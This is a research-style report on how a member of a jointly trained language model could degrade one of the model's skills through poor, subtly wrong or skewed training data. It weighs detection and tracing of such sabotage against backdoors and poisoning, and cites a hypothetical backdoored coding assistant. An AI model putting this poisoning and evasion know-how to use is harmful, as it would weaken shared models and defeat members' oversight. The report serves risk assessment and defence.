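# Covert degradation of a jointly trained AI model through contributed data: judging the risk and tracing the source

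## What a degrading data contribution is and how it differs from a backdoor

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It gets its abilities from training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and worked examples. Usually one company chooses all of this data. The backers of a few projects want several states or institutions to build a single joint model, with each member supplying part of the data, computing power or staff. A member's contribution is either the data it supplies or the changes to the model from training on data it does not share.

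Nobody reads all the data that goes into a joint model, and each member takes the others' contributions partly on trust. A degrading contribution is one that leaves the model worse at some task, such as analysing malicious software or solving chemistry problems, than an honest and competent contribution would have. The term covers accidents as well as deliberate acts. Covert sabotage is the narrower case in which a member degrades the model on purpose and passes the material off as ordinary data. The people who judge a shared model will first see a disappointing score or a messy data set, and then have to work out whether sabotage was the cause.

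### How training works and where a member's data enters

Training starts with pretraining. The developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced that error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of skill at the tasks that appear in the text. What it learns depends heavily on the data mixture, the proportions of different kinds of data. At intervals, the developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training.

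Many developers then run a shorter stage on selected data, often called mid-training or annealing. They choose cleaner and denser sources, raise the share of subjects they want the model to be good at (often mathematics, code and science), and gradually shrink the nudges so that the weights settle. Because this stage uses far less text, each data set in it makes up a larger share of the training data.

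Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training favours those that score well with human raters or an automatic check, such as a test suite for code.

A member could contribute data at every stage of training. A national library's digitised holdings could go into pretraining, an academy's selection of good review articles into the stage on selected data, and a security agency's worked incident analyses into post-training. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) examine how much harm an attacker could do through data at these stages when a single company builds the model. They regard poisoned training data as the main route of attack and sort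 the risk by the access an attacker has. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer's pretraining run picks it up, but the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. They call this "spray and pray". Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker needs somebody inside. They also think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly, because they are more alert to poison on the open internet than to threats from their own staff.

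A member of a joint project fits neither description. It doesn't need to break in because it has been invited to contribute data. It can supply data for any of the stages, and it may have sat on the committee that wrote the filtering rules. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, it has something close to an insider's access, though it is not an employee.

A member can also degrade the model without sharing any data. In federated learning, each member trains a copy of the model on data it keeps and sends back only the update, meaning the change in the weights. The centre merges the updates into the shared model. Banerjee and Aarne rate direct tampering with weights as a lesser threat, because developers can compare the model with saved checkpoints and notice a sudden degradation. This reasoning applies only partly to a federated project, because every member routinely changes the weights, and an update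 from properly executed training on mediocre text need not contain anything that looks like tampering.

### Project Tapestry and the Oxford proposal

Project Tapestry is a real attempt to train a model jointly. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition for open AI research and software, launched it in April 2026, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. The coalition's co-founder Anthony Annunziata said at an AI Alliance event in New York that it spans 205 organisations in 29 countries. A much smaller group works on Tapestry. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists BharatGen (India's government-backed programme for language models), Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in the United States and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, the web archive Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA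 are joining for the current phase.

States take part mostly through institutions of this kind. In June the AI Alliance (2026) announced that BharatGen would anchor India's role and that Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology group FPT were engaged. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), a press release of 1 October, reports that the project's leaders met Vietnam's General Secretary and ministers in New York. The participants affirmed an intention to collaborate on a Vietnamese national model, which is less binding than a contract.

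The "N+1" design has one shared base model and any number of national or institutional versions, which their holders own outright. A participating site receives the base, continues training it on its own data and returns an update. The centre reviews and merges the updates, sends out the improved base, and the cycle repeats. Each holder can then adapt its own version to its language, laws and industries. A weakness in the shared base passes into every version built on it, unless the holder notices and has the data to repair it.

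About thirty researchers and institutional partners worked out this architecture in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, they discussed four ways for a member to contribute data, which differ a good deal in what the other members could check:

- Open data, which anyone may share freely. Every other member, and every outsider, can read it.
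- Data on which the consortium may train but which it may not redistribute. The consortium's own staff can inspect it; independent experts may not get the chance.
- Data that stays on the member's own computers, with only model updates going back. The others receive numbers, plus whatever description of the data the member provides.
- Data that a member uses only in its own national version. The consortium never sees it, and since nothing returns to the base it cannot degrade the joint model at all.

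The third arrangement makes a joint model harder to judge because the other members have to rely on the supplier's word. It exists for good reasons, since some data legally cannot leave its country. AI Alliance asks contributors to describe their data's provenance, licence, privacy status, quality and jurisdiction, but this description also comes from the supplier.

Project Tapestry finished Milestone Zero on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, in two proofs of concept, one of which BharatGen and Monash ran together. Milestone One, planned for September to November, extends the method to many sites and turns a version 0.1 set of data-governance requirements into a framework that partners can sign. By the end of November, the AI Alliance had posted no results from it, and its latest Tapestry post,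 dated 21 October, recapped a meetup. The roadmap includes a small first base model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 at the earliest, if there is enough computing power, data and money. The arrangements for catching bad contributions are also at an early stage. On the project's technical website, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the work groups on data quality, threat models and evaluation were still provisional in June.

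The Oxford proposal is more ambitious but has not been carried out. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to keep up with the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the European Union 5. The partners would pool computing power, talent and data in a "semi-distributed" arrangement with a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state. They would pretrain a common foundation together, and each could build different uses on top. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues cite work on federated learning by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can combine computing power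 without centralising sensitive data.

Abecassis and colleagues observe that most of the data for a frontier model is already public, and that the expensive, hard-to-get part is expert labelling and annotation. Under the memo's proposal, members would share the cost of cleaning and labelling data and add proprietary data sets of their own, some of them from domestic industry. This makes economic sense, but it would concentrate the members' own data in small, specialised sets that few others have the expertise to check. One member may supply most of the data in such a set, so its domain share, meaning the fraction of all training data on a subject that comes from that member, could be high. Abecassis and colleagues consider the risk that foreign providers of computing power might inject vulnerabilities or manipulate the model's behaviour, but they do not consider tampering by the partners.

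### Three kinds of degrading contribution

Some contributions degrade a model because they are of low quality. They contain little to learn from, or their text was damaged while being prepared. Suppose a university scans forty years of chemistry journals, and the text-recognition software turns subscripts, charges and reaction arrows into stray characters. The prose around the equations is mostly readable and no sentence is false, but a model trained on the whole archive could still learn little about how to balance a reaction. Anyone who opens a few files will see the problem.

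Subtly wrong data is fluent, well formatted and on topic, but its content contains errors. For example, an observatory might supply a star catalogue with explanatory notes in which someone has mixed up parsecs and light-years. One parsec is about 3.26 light-years, so every distance would be off by the same factor and the notes would still be consistent with one another. A filter for bad spelling or duplicate text would let all of it pass. An astronomer who checked the notes would catch the error.

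Mixture-skewing data may contain no fault in any single document. Suppose a national computer emergency team contributes its archive of incident reports, and nine in ten concern phishing e-mails because that is what the public reports. Each report is accurate, but network intrusions hardly appear. If that team also has a high domain share, what the joint model learns about cyber defence will roughly match what the public reports to the team. A reviewer who reads documents one at a time will never find this fault, because it lies in the proportions of topics across the archive. The same imbalance arises when a member holds better material and does not send it, and then there is no delivered file to inspect.

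Real contributions will often mix these types, but the divisions are still useful because each type needs a different check: reading the text, consulting an expert in the subject, or computing statistics over the whole dataset.

### Sabotage, subversion and honest error

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or wasteful of computing power. Degrading data contributions belong in this category. In model subversion, the attacker gets the model itself to work for the attacker's ends. The mildest form is systematic ideological bias. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, are more serious. The most serious form would be "sophisticated secret loyalties", in which a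 model schemes for the attacker across all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the capacity for this.

In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a coding assistant with a backdoor writes exploitable bugs, but only when it detects signs that it is working on American software. In a test without those signs, its work looks normal. If the assistant instead wrote slightly less secure code for everyone, it would have a degraded skill, which any adequate test of secure programming would show. However, there would be no trigger to find, no strange string in the data and no odd behaviour to provoke. The assistant would just be somewhat worse than it might have been. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because it shows up in tests, but that depends on knowing what score to expect.

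Evidence about backdoors is not enough to draw conclusions about degradation. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor teaches the model to respond to a trigger that may appear nowhere else in the data, so no other documents counteract the training. Data meant to lower a skill competes with every sound document on the same subject. A few hundred documents would therefore probably not be enough to degrade a skill, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

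Their real-world case is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1. Users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. This is evidence that outside text can reach a model's training and change its behaviour. But the attacker was one person, the model belonged to one company, and the effect was a backdoor with no loss of skill. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a partner in a joint model could degrade its skill in chemistry.

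Political bias also differs from degradation in that members may disagree about whether it is a defect, whereas none of them would want the model to give the wrong distance to a star. Banerjee and Aarne point out that evaluators can find a consistent slant by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics, but that any standard of neutrality is partly a matter of judgement. Agreeing on a standard is harder for a joint model because cultural adaptation is one of its aims. Tapestry's own experiments, for example, were designed to change how a model reflects Indian and Vietnamese culture. One member may regard such a change as an improvement and another may not.

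The distinction is not always clear. Banerjee and Aarne imagine intelligence analysts who rely on a system that consistently underestimates an adversary's capabilities. Such a system is less accurate, but its errors also favour somebody. A workable rule is to call a contribution degrading if it makes the model depart from a correct answer without a trigger, whoever benefits.

Honest error can look identical to sabotage in the data. The garbled journals and the muddled star catalogue would be the same files, byte for byte, if someone had spoiled them deliberately. The difference is in what the member knew and intended, which has to be established from evidence outside the files. A joint model can also come out weak when every contribution is sound. In Milestone Zero, AI Alliance found that halving the number of merges between sites, with the total amount of training unchanged, made the result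 about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more processors and a better network, finished its data early and took in only a couple of updates from its Australian peer. If the final model had lacked a skill that the Australian data should have taught, someone who looked only at that model might have suspected a bad contribution from Monash.

### What covert sabotage would have to achieve

For covert sabotage to succeed, five things have to be true of the same contribution.

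1. The data lowers the chosen skill. It has to do so against whatever sound material the other members supply on the subject, which is why domain share matters so much.

2. Other skills hold up. A model that gets worse at everything invites the members to scrap the run and look for a fault. This is harder than it sounds, because skills overlap: physics leans on mathematics, and much of cyber defence leans on ordinary programming.

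3. The effect survives filtering and later training. Filters may discard the data, and the stage on selected data or post-training may teach the skill again. Banerjee and Aarne do describe one attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge with a full account of the method still failed to pick out the poisoned samples. That attack implants a behaviour, however, and a degrading contribution would have to last through the later stages too. In an N+1 design it must also outlast the repairs that individual members make to their own versions.

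4. The fall goes unnoticed. Members test the model, and a large drop in an important field would be hard to miss. A small one in a field with few good tests is another matter. Tapestry also accepts evaluation data sets as contributions, so the member with the most expertise in a subject could end up supplying both the lessons and the exam.

5. Nobody can pin the fall on the member. Banerjee and Aarne name the risk of attribution as a restraint on states, and a partner has more to lose than an outsider, beginning with its access to the model. Tapestry's planners have discussed keeping a history of contributions from which they could withdraw a single update. Yet the security work group's list includes secure aggregation, a technique that lets the centre add up all the updates without seeing any one of them. It protects the members' private data, and it would also make a bad update harder to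 trace.

A contribution that meets every condition except the last still weakens the model, but the sabotage is not covert. One that fails either of the first two causes a nuisance or a general breakdown rather than the targeted weakening discussed here.

Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. More bad data should lower the skill further, but it also gives the filters and testers more to find. A drop small enough to pass for chance may be too small to be worth causing. The member with the highest domain share has the best opportunity to weaken the model in that field, but is also the one the others will suspect first.

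## How poor or badly proportioned data lowers one skill

Most facts have to turn up many times in the training data, in different wordings, before a language model can use them to answer a question. A contribution can therefore weaken a skill without a single false sentence in it. Good text on the subject may be missing, or there may be so much other text that the model rarely meets it. Copies of a few documents may take up room that new ones should have had. The documents may also be on the right subject and say very little. All of this comes down to the model getting fewer useful lessons than it should have. (False statements are a separate problem, because they also teach a wrong answer.)

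The clearest evidence comes from developers who removed material about weapons from a model's training data for safety. Their experiments include a second model that differs only in having been trained on that material, a control that an investigation of a joint model usually lacks.

### Removing a subject on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough of these experiments, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected data. They trained one model on all of the data and the others on data with most of the text related to biological threats removed.

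The stronger of the two filters crudely removed every training document that contained two or more specialist terms from a list. Another language model had compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the later one, including a good deal of harmless biology. The filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Any difference in scores therefore came from the missing subject and not from a shorter training run.

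The usual benchmark for what the models knew is a set of multiple-choice questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. So they built a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

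So a model can lose its knowledge of one subject and keep its other abilities. The missing subject was also hard to teach afterwards, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it. In a design such as Project Tapestry's, the holder of a national version may therefore need more than a few hundred million tokens of its own data to repair a weak base model. The filtered models did answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool would hide part of the gap from users.

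Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on ordinary data and the other on data from which a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) had removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They added data from a larger pool to the filtered set to keep the number of examples equal. Accuracy on questions about the removed subjects fell from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent (each ±0.4). Guessing gives 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, and the unfiltered version scored not far above guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

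One of the filters Chen and colleagues tested added a second check by the classifier that had performed best in their comparison on artificial test documents. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the forbidden questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. The team controlled the entire data set and could train several models to compare filters, but still misjudged which documents were teaching the skill. A member of a joint project would have to make the same judgement with much less information.

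The largest reported effect is from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked individual words and phrases about medicine, and the training program skipped those instead of discarding whole documents. For example, it would skip a medical aside in an article about farming and keep the rest of the article.

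The researchers expressed the damage as a loss of computing power. They measured how badly a filtered model predicted the text of medical papers, then worked out how little training an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead, it was about 1/30. Prediction error falls slowly as computing power grows, so a modest difference in error corresponds to an enormous difference in training, and the 7,000 figure doesn't mean the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. The model scored around chance on two sets of exam questions, one from Indian medical entrance exams and one in the style of the American licensing exam, and gave mostly useless answers to health questions. It became slightly worse at biology, which is closely related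 to medicine, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities.

### Why one member has less power than a filter

In all three experiments the developer searched the whole corpus, but a member of a joint project controls only its own contribution. It can withhold its good medical text or replace it with worthless data, but the medical text from the open web and the other members remains in the corpus.

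Rathi and Radford degraded their classifier by flipping some of its labels at random, so that the filter missed more medical text and removed more harmless text. While errors were rare, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A member who spoils only its own files is like a filter that misses everyone else's. The comparison isn't exact, since the random errors were spread evenly across the corpus and one member's files would not be. But if letting a little more text through weakens a filter this much, someone who can alter only a tenth of the material on a subject will not come near the results above.

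Models can also learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional quotations in English articles. They found that filtering worked better on larger models, up to the largest they trained, which had 1.8 billion parameters. But they warn that the trend might reverse and that a very capable model could learn a subject from the few samples that get past the filter. That would further limit what any one member could take away from a frontier-scale joint model.

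Public text makes up for withheld data better in some subjects than in others. Textbooks, journals and websites cover medicine and molecular biology extensively, and no member holds more than a small fraction of that material. But a member may hold nearly all the text in a language with few speakers online, or nearly all the fault records for a type of reactor that only its country runs. Abecassis and colleagues wanted members of the Oxford partnership to contribute proprietary data of exactly this kind. Withholding it comes close to what O'Brien and colleagues did with a filter, so the filtering experiments give something like an upper limit on how much withholding can lower a skill. A member approaches that limit as its share of the domain's data approaches the whole.

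They are an upper limit on at least the harm a member can do by leaving text out. A member can also add text, which a filter cannot do.

### Noise, junk and repetition

Adding random text to the training data does surprisingly little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 124 million parameters on a web corpus of 8 billion tokens. They added random strings of tokens to the corpus to stand in for the garbled pages that web crawlers collect. The model's prediction error on clean text rose by 0.2 per cent with 5 per cent noise and by about 1 per cent with 20 per cent noise, partly because the noisy models saw less clean text in the same number of training steps. Accuracy on four text-classification tasks hardly changed.

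Ru and colleagues say this happens because noise and real text don't overlap. No sentence in a real article begins with a random string, so what the model learns (very slowly) about random strings has almost no bearing on its predictions for real sentences. This is somewhat reassuring for the chemistry archive with garbled equations described earlier, because the damage would consist mainly of the chemistry that the archive failed to teach. But in one variant with a different kind of noise, average accuracy on the four tasks fell by about one and a half points, even though the prediction error on clean text was lower than with ordinary noise. A project that measures only prediction error could miss such a drop.

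Text that looks like knowledge is more harmful than gibberish because the model tries to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies, which let them count exactly how many facts a model had stored. They first trained models on biographies of a fixed set of people, showing each one 100 times. Then they trained again with junk added, so that seven-eighths of all tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The model saw the useful facts as often as before, but the amount it stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. With 300 exposures, it still stored a factor of 3 less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 exposures the shortfall was a factor of 1.3.

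The gap between these results and those on noise has several causes. The share of bad data was much larger here, at seven-eighths rather than 20 per cent. Counting stored facts is also a harsher measure than average prediction error, which mostly reflects grammar and ordinary phrasing. And the junk biographies looked just like the useful ones, so the model had no signal for which to store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this last explanation by putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page carries its site's name. With the marker, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. The model learned to associate the marker with useful text, although its meaning was never specified. A joint project can easily add this protection, since it knows which member each document came from and can name that member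 in the text.

The evidence on whether repetition harms a model is mixed. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled the seven-eighths with variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people, the useful facts suffered no loss. The model learned the 1,000 biographies quickly and had capacity to spare. But Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had found earlier, in 2022, that repeating a small part of a training set many times could weaken the model as a whole. The effect depends partly on what the repeats displace. A thousand copies of one incident report do no harm to the other reports, but if they replace a thousand different reports, the model doesn't learn what it would have learned from those.

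Repetition can also leave a model unable to use facts it has memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li note from their earlier work that a model trained on a single fixed wording of each biography can recite it but answer almost no questions about the person. When the same facts came in many wordings, the model could use them. A contribution made by filling in one report template over and over could therefore look large and contain only accurate statements, yet leave the model unable to apply them.

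Machine-generated text also does harm in some cases and not in others. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, and the trained model stored nearly as many facts as it did from the original data, with a slight loss from irrelevant details that the rewriting had added. The language model was rewording facts that were already correct. When models learn from the output of earlier models over several generations, however, they lose rare material first, while common patterns survive. Researchers call this model collapse. The specialised knowledge in a joint model is rare material by definition, so a member who used a chatbot to pad out a thin archive would probably do more damage to the obscure parts of its subject than to the basics. None of these experiments measured that effect in one member's share of a larger mixture.

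Developers also worry about text that is perfectly readable and merely shallow. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four finished models and trained them further on posts from Twitter/X. They picked out junk in two ways. One selected short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and used long posts that nobody had reacted to as the comparison. The other had a language model sort posts by content into sensational and substantial ones. They then mixed junk and comparison posts in different proportions. One of the four, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, gave these scores on a benchmark of school science questions when it reasoned step by step:

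| Share of junk in the extra training | Junk chosen by popularity and length | Junk chosen by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 |

Without any of the posts, the model scored 77.2.

For a joint model, the rows above the bottom one matter more than the bottom row, which got most of the press attention. With one-fifth junk, the model's score fell by less than a point under the first definition and not at all under the second. Under the second definition, one-fifth decent posts was enough to bring the score back to normal. The other members' data can protect the model from one member's junk. In the top row of the first column, even the comparison posts left the model five points below where it started, so training only on tweets lowered its score whether or not they were popular.

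Xing and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that the model had mostly stopped reasoning before it answered, as might be expected after training on short posts. Even after they retrained the worst-affected model on ordinary instruction examples amounting to nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, it remained 17 points below the original on the science questions. Training on the junk also made the model worse at finding information in long documents and at refusing harmful requests. Because the decline is general, a member who wanted to weaken only the model's chemistry could not count on this sort of junk.

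These results come from extra training at the end on about a million tokens, with no other data included, so they are a better guide to the later stages of training than to the main one. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, a contribution of 5 billion tokens would be 1 per cent of the data in the main stage and 10 per cent of the data in the stage on selected data.

### How the data mixture decides what a model learns

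Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that when a subject's share of the training data falls below a certain level, a model may learn nothing about it, rather than proportionally less. They mixed invented biographies into web text in different proportions and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the mixture, but 80 per cent of the facts in them when they made up 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20 per cent of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model trained sixteen times longer, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, still learned almost nothing from them.

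They explain it by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model has limited room, and training fills that room with whatever reduces the overall error most. Suppose the error on web text falls with model size M as C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the error by Aα·M^(−α−1). A biographical fact that makes up a small fraction f of the training text earns its place only if it lowers the error by more than that, and what it saves is proportional to f. The fact therefore has to appear with a frequency of at least about

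f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

When a fact makes up too small a share of the training data, the model does better to use its capacity for web text, however often training repeats the fact. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum share needed fell as model size rose, with a measured exponent of 1.15 where the theory had predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

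Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears in training, not on the size of the data set. Gu and colleagues trained a model on 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none of them. When they removed 44 per cent of the biographies and let the rest take up the same amount of the training data, each remaining one appeared more often and accuracy rose to about 40 per cent. When they removed only 37.5 per cent, accuracy was nearly zero. A member that contributes every obscure record in its archive could therefore teach the model less than one that contributes a selection.

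It also means that an average score can hide the complete loss of a fact. If a fact was only just common enough to learn, and one member's documents contain half of all mentions of it, spoiling those documents removes it altogether. Real subjects consist of many facts with different frequencies, so they will not all vanish at once, and Gu and colleagues expect sudden jumps to be less visible in such data. The subject's overall score would fall gradually as individual facts were lost. They did see a similar jump for a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't confined to names and dates. Because the threshold depends on model size, a small trial model may show no benefit from data that a large one would learn well.

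The effect of proportions is milder outside the laboratory. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained models on up to a trillion tokens, adjusting the mixture during training according to an estimate of how much each kind of text was helping. This raised scores by an average of 2 per cent across nine benchmarks. The starting mixture was already sensible, though. A deliberately lopsided one could lower scores by more than that, particularly in a single subject, but they didn't test this.

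Wang and colleagues also found that the most useful mixture changes during training and differs between models of different sizes. This makes it hard to accuse anyone of skewing the data. If there is no single correct proportion of phishing reports to network intrusions, a national team whose archive runs nine to one can fairly say that nobody told it what proportion to supply. A project that specifies the balance in advance could at least compare the delivery with that specification.

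### A worked example of domain share and dilution

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a joint model's training data includes 50 billion tokens on a subject such as materials science. Suppose also that the model's avoidable error, the part that more good data could remove, is proportional to the amount of useful data raised to the power of minus 0.1. Researchers often find that error falls with data along a curve of this general shape, but the exponent here is an assumption.

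If a fraction s of the subject's data is worthless, the avoidable error is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−0.1). Suppose one member supplied 30 of the subject's 50 billion tokens, a domain share of 60 per cent, and all 30 billion are worthless. That leaves 20 billion useful tokens, so the factor is (20/50)^(−0.1), or 1.096, and avoidable error rises by about 10 per cent. If only 5 billion tokens are worthless, the factor is (45/50)^(−0.1), or 1.011, and the rise is about 1 per cent.

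To turn this into a benchmark score, suppose the model would have answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly with sound data, and that the remaining 20 points of error are all avoidable.

| Worthless data, out of 50 billion tokens | Rise in avoidable error | Score, from a starting point of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1% | 79.8 |
| 15 billion | 4% | 79.3 |
| 30 billion | 10% | 78.1 |
| 45 billion | 26% | 74.8 |
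| 49 billion | 48% | 70.4 |

A member that supplies a tenth of the data on a subject can lower the model's score by a fifth of a point, which nobody is likely to notice and which hardly seems worth a saboteur's trouble. Even the member that supplies 60 per cent lowers it by less than two points. The curve is flat because the model learns most of the subject from the first few billion tokens, and it still learns this much as long as someone supplies them. The score falls a long way only when almost all the data on the subject is bad.

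The estimate depends on the assumed exponent. With an exponent of 0.2, the 60 per cent member would raise avoidable error by 20 per cent instead of 10. A smooth curve also leaves out the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, so the model might lose particular facts entirely while its score barely changed. The calculation also treats worthless text as neutral, but the loss would be greater if that text resembled the good text closely enough to compete with it for the model's capacity, as the junk biographies did.

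A member can also shrink a subject's share of the corpus by adding text on other subjects. Suppose the corpus is 10 trillion tokens, so that the 50 billion on materials science make up 0.5 per cent of it. Another member then contributes 5 trillion tokens of genuine but unrelated text, perhaps parliamentary records or web pages in its own language. If the project samples text in proportion to its quantity, the share for materials science falls by a third, to 0.33 per cent (50 billion out of 15 trillion).

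The effect on the skill depends on how long the project trains. If it trains on only 10 trillion tokens whatever the size of the corpus, the model now sees about 33 billion tokens of materials science instead of 50 billion, and on the same curve avoidable error rises by about 4 per cent. If it trains on all 15 trillion, the model still sees all 50 billion, and the curve predicts no change. The skill could still suffer under the knapsack argument, because each fact's share of the corpus has fallen by a third and some facts may drop below the threshold.

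The project can avoid this problem by fixing each subject's weight in advance, rather than letting the weights depend on how much text contributors supply. If materials science is set at 0.5 per cent of the training mix, adding 5 trillion tokens of parliamentary records does not reduce that share, because the records displace only other text in their own category.

Fixed weights do not help, however, against worthless text within the subject. The 30 billion bad tokens still take up three-fifths of the materials science allocation. If the project finds and removes them, the remaining 20 billion tokens have to fill an allocation of 50 billion, so the model trains on each document two and a half times.

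## How subtly wrong data lowers one skill

Suppose someone asks a model for the product of a particular chemical reaction. If nothing in the training data covered the reaction, the model will guess, and its guess may change from one attempt to the next. If many documents named the same wrong product, the model will probably name it every time and supply a plausible mechanism. Both models would get the question wrong in an exam, but a user who asks twice may notice that the guessing model's answers differ. The user would get no such warning from the model that learned the wrong product. That error is also harder to fix than a gap, because accurate training text has to outweigh the false documents as well as supply the right answer.

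### How a model learns from sources that disagree

A joint model will nearly always train on correct documents about a subject as well as wrong ones. When documents continue the same sentence in different ways, the model's average prediction error is lowest if it gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the text. So if w documents give the wrong answer to a question and c documents give the right one in similar words, a model that had learned the text perfectly would give the wrong answer with probability

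w / (w + c).

With 10 wrong documents and 90 right ones, the model would be wrong one time in ten if its answers were picked at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. Many benchmarks score only the most likely answer, which stays right until the wrong documents outnumber the right ones. Scores on such a benchmark would not change as the share of wrong documents rose from zero to 49 per cent, although users would get wrong answers more and more often.

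Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models copy the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions in their training data or favour the correct ones. The training data contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. A model that copied the proportions would put half its probability on the correct solution. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another the same false rule produced every error in a given type of problem.

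A model with 86 million parameters put 59 per cent of its probability on the correct solution against random errors, but only 49 per cent against the consistent rule, which amounts to no preference. Results were similar for models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, which put about 55 to 57 per cent on the correct solution against random errors and about 50 per cent against a consistent rule. The difference was greater when the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions. They solved 53 per cent of the problems after training with random errors and 36 per cent after training with consistent ones.

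A likely reason is that random errors follow no common pattern, so learning one doesn't help a model predict the next, whereas a model that learns a false rule can predict every wrong solution of its type. The star catalogue described earlier contains a consistent error, because every distance is off by the same factor. The same number of random typing errors in that catalogue would probably do less harm. Reviewers who only count the errors in a sample will miss this difference.

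The proportion of false examples still matters. When 60 per cent of the examples followed the false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons, and at 80 per cent they favoured it in 90 per cent. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36 per cent of the probability, although it made up only 20 per cent of the text.

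This preprint has one author and tests small models, mostly on mathematics. An earlier version claimed that models prefer whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim after two experiments designed to support it turned out to measure something else. In one unexplained exception to the main result, models did favor correct answers over those produced by a consistent rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem. But the main result held for ordinary prose. When Krestnikov changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan", the models showed no preference for the true version.

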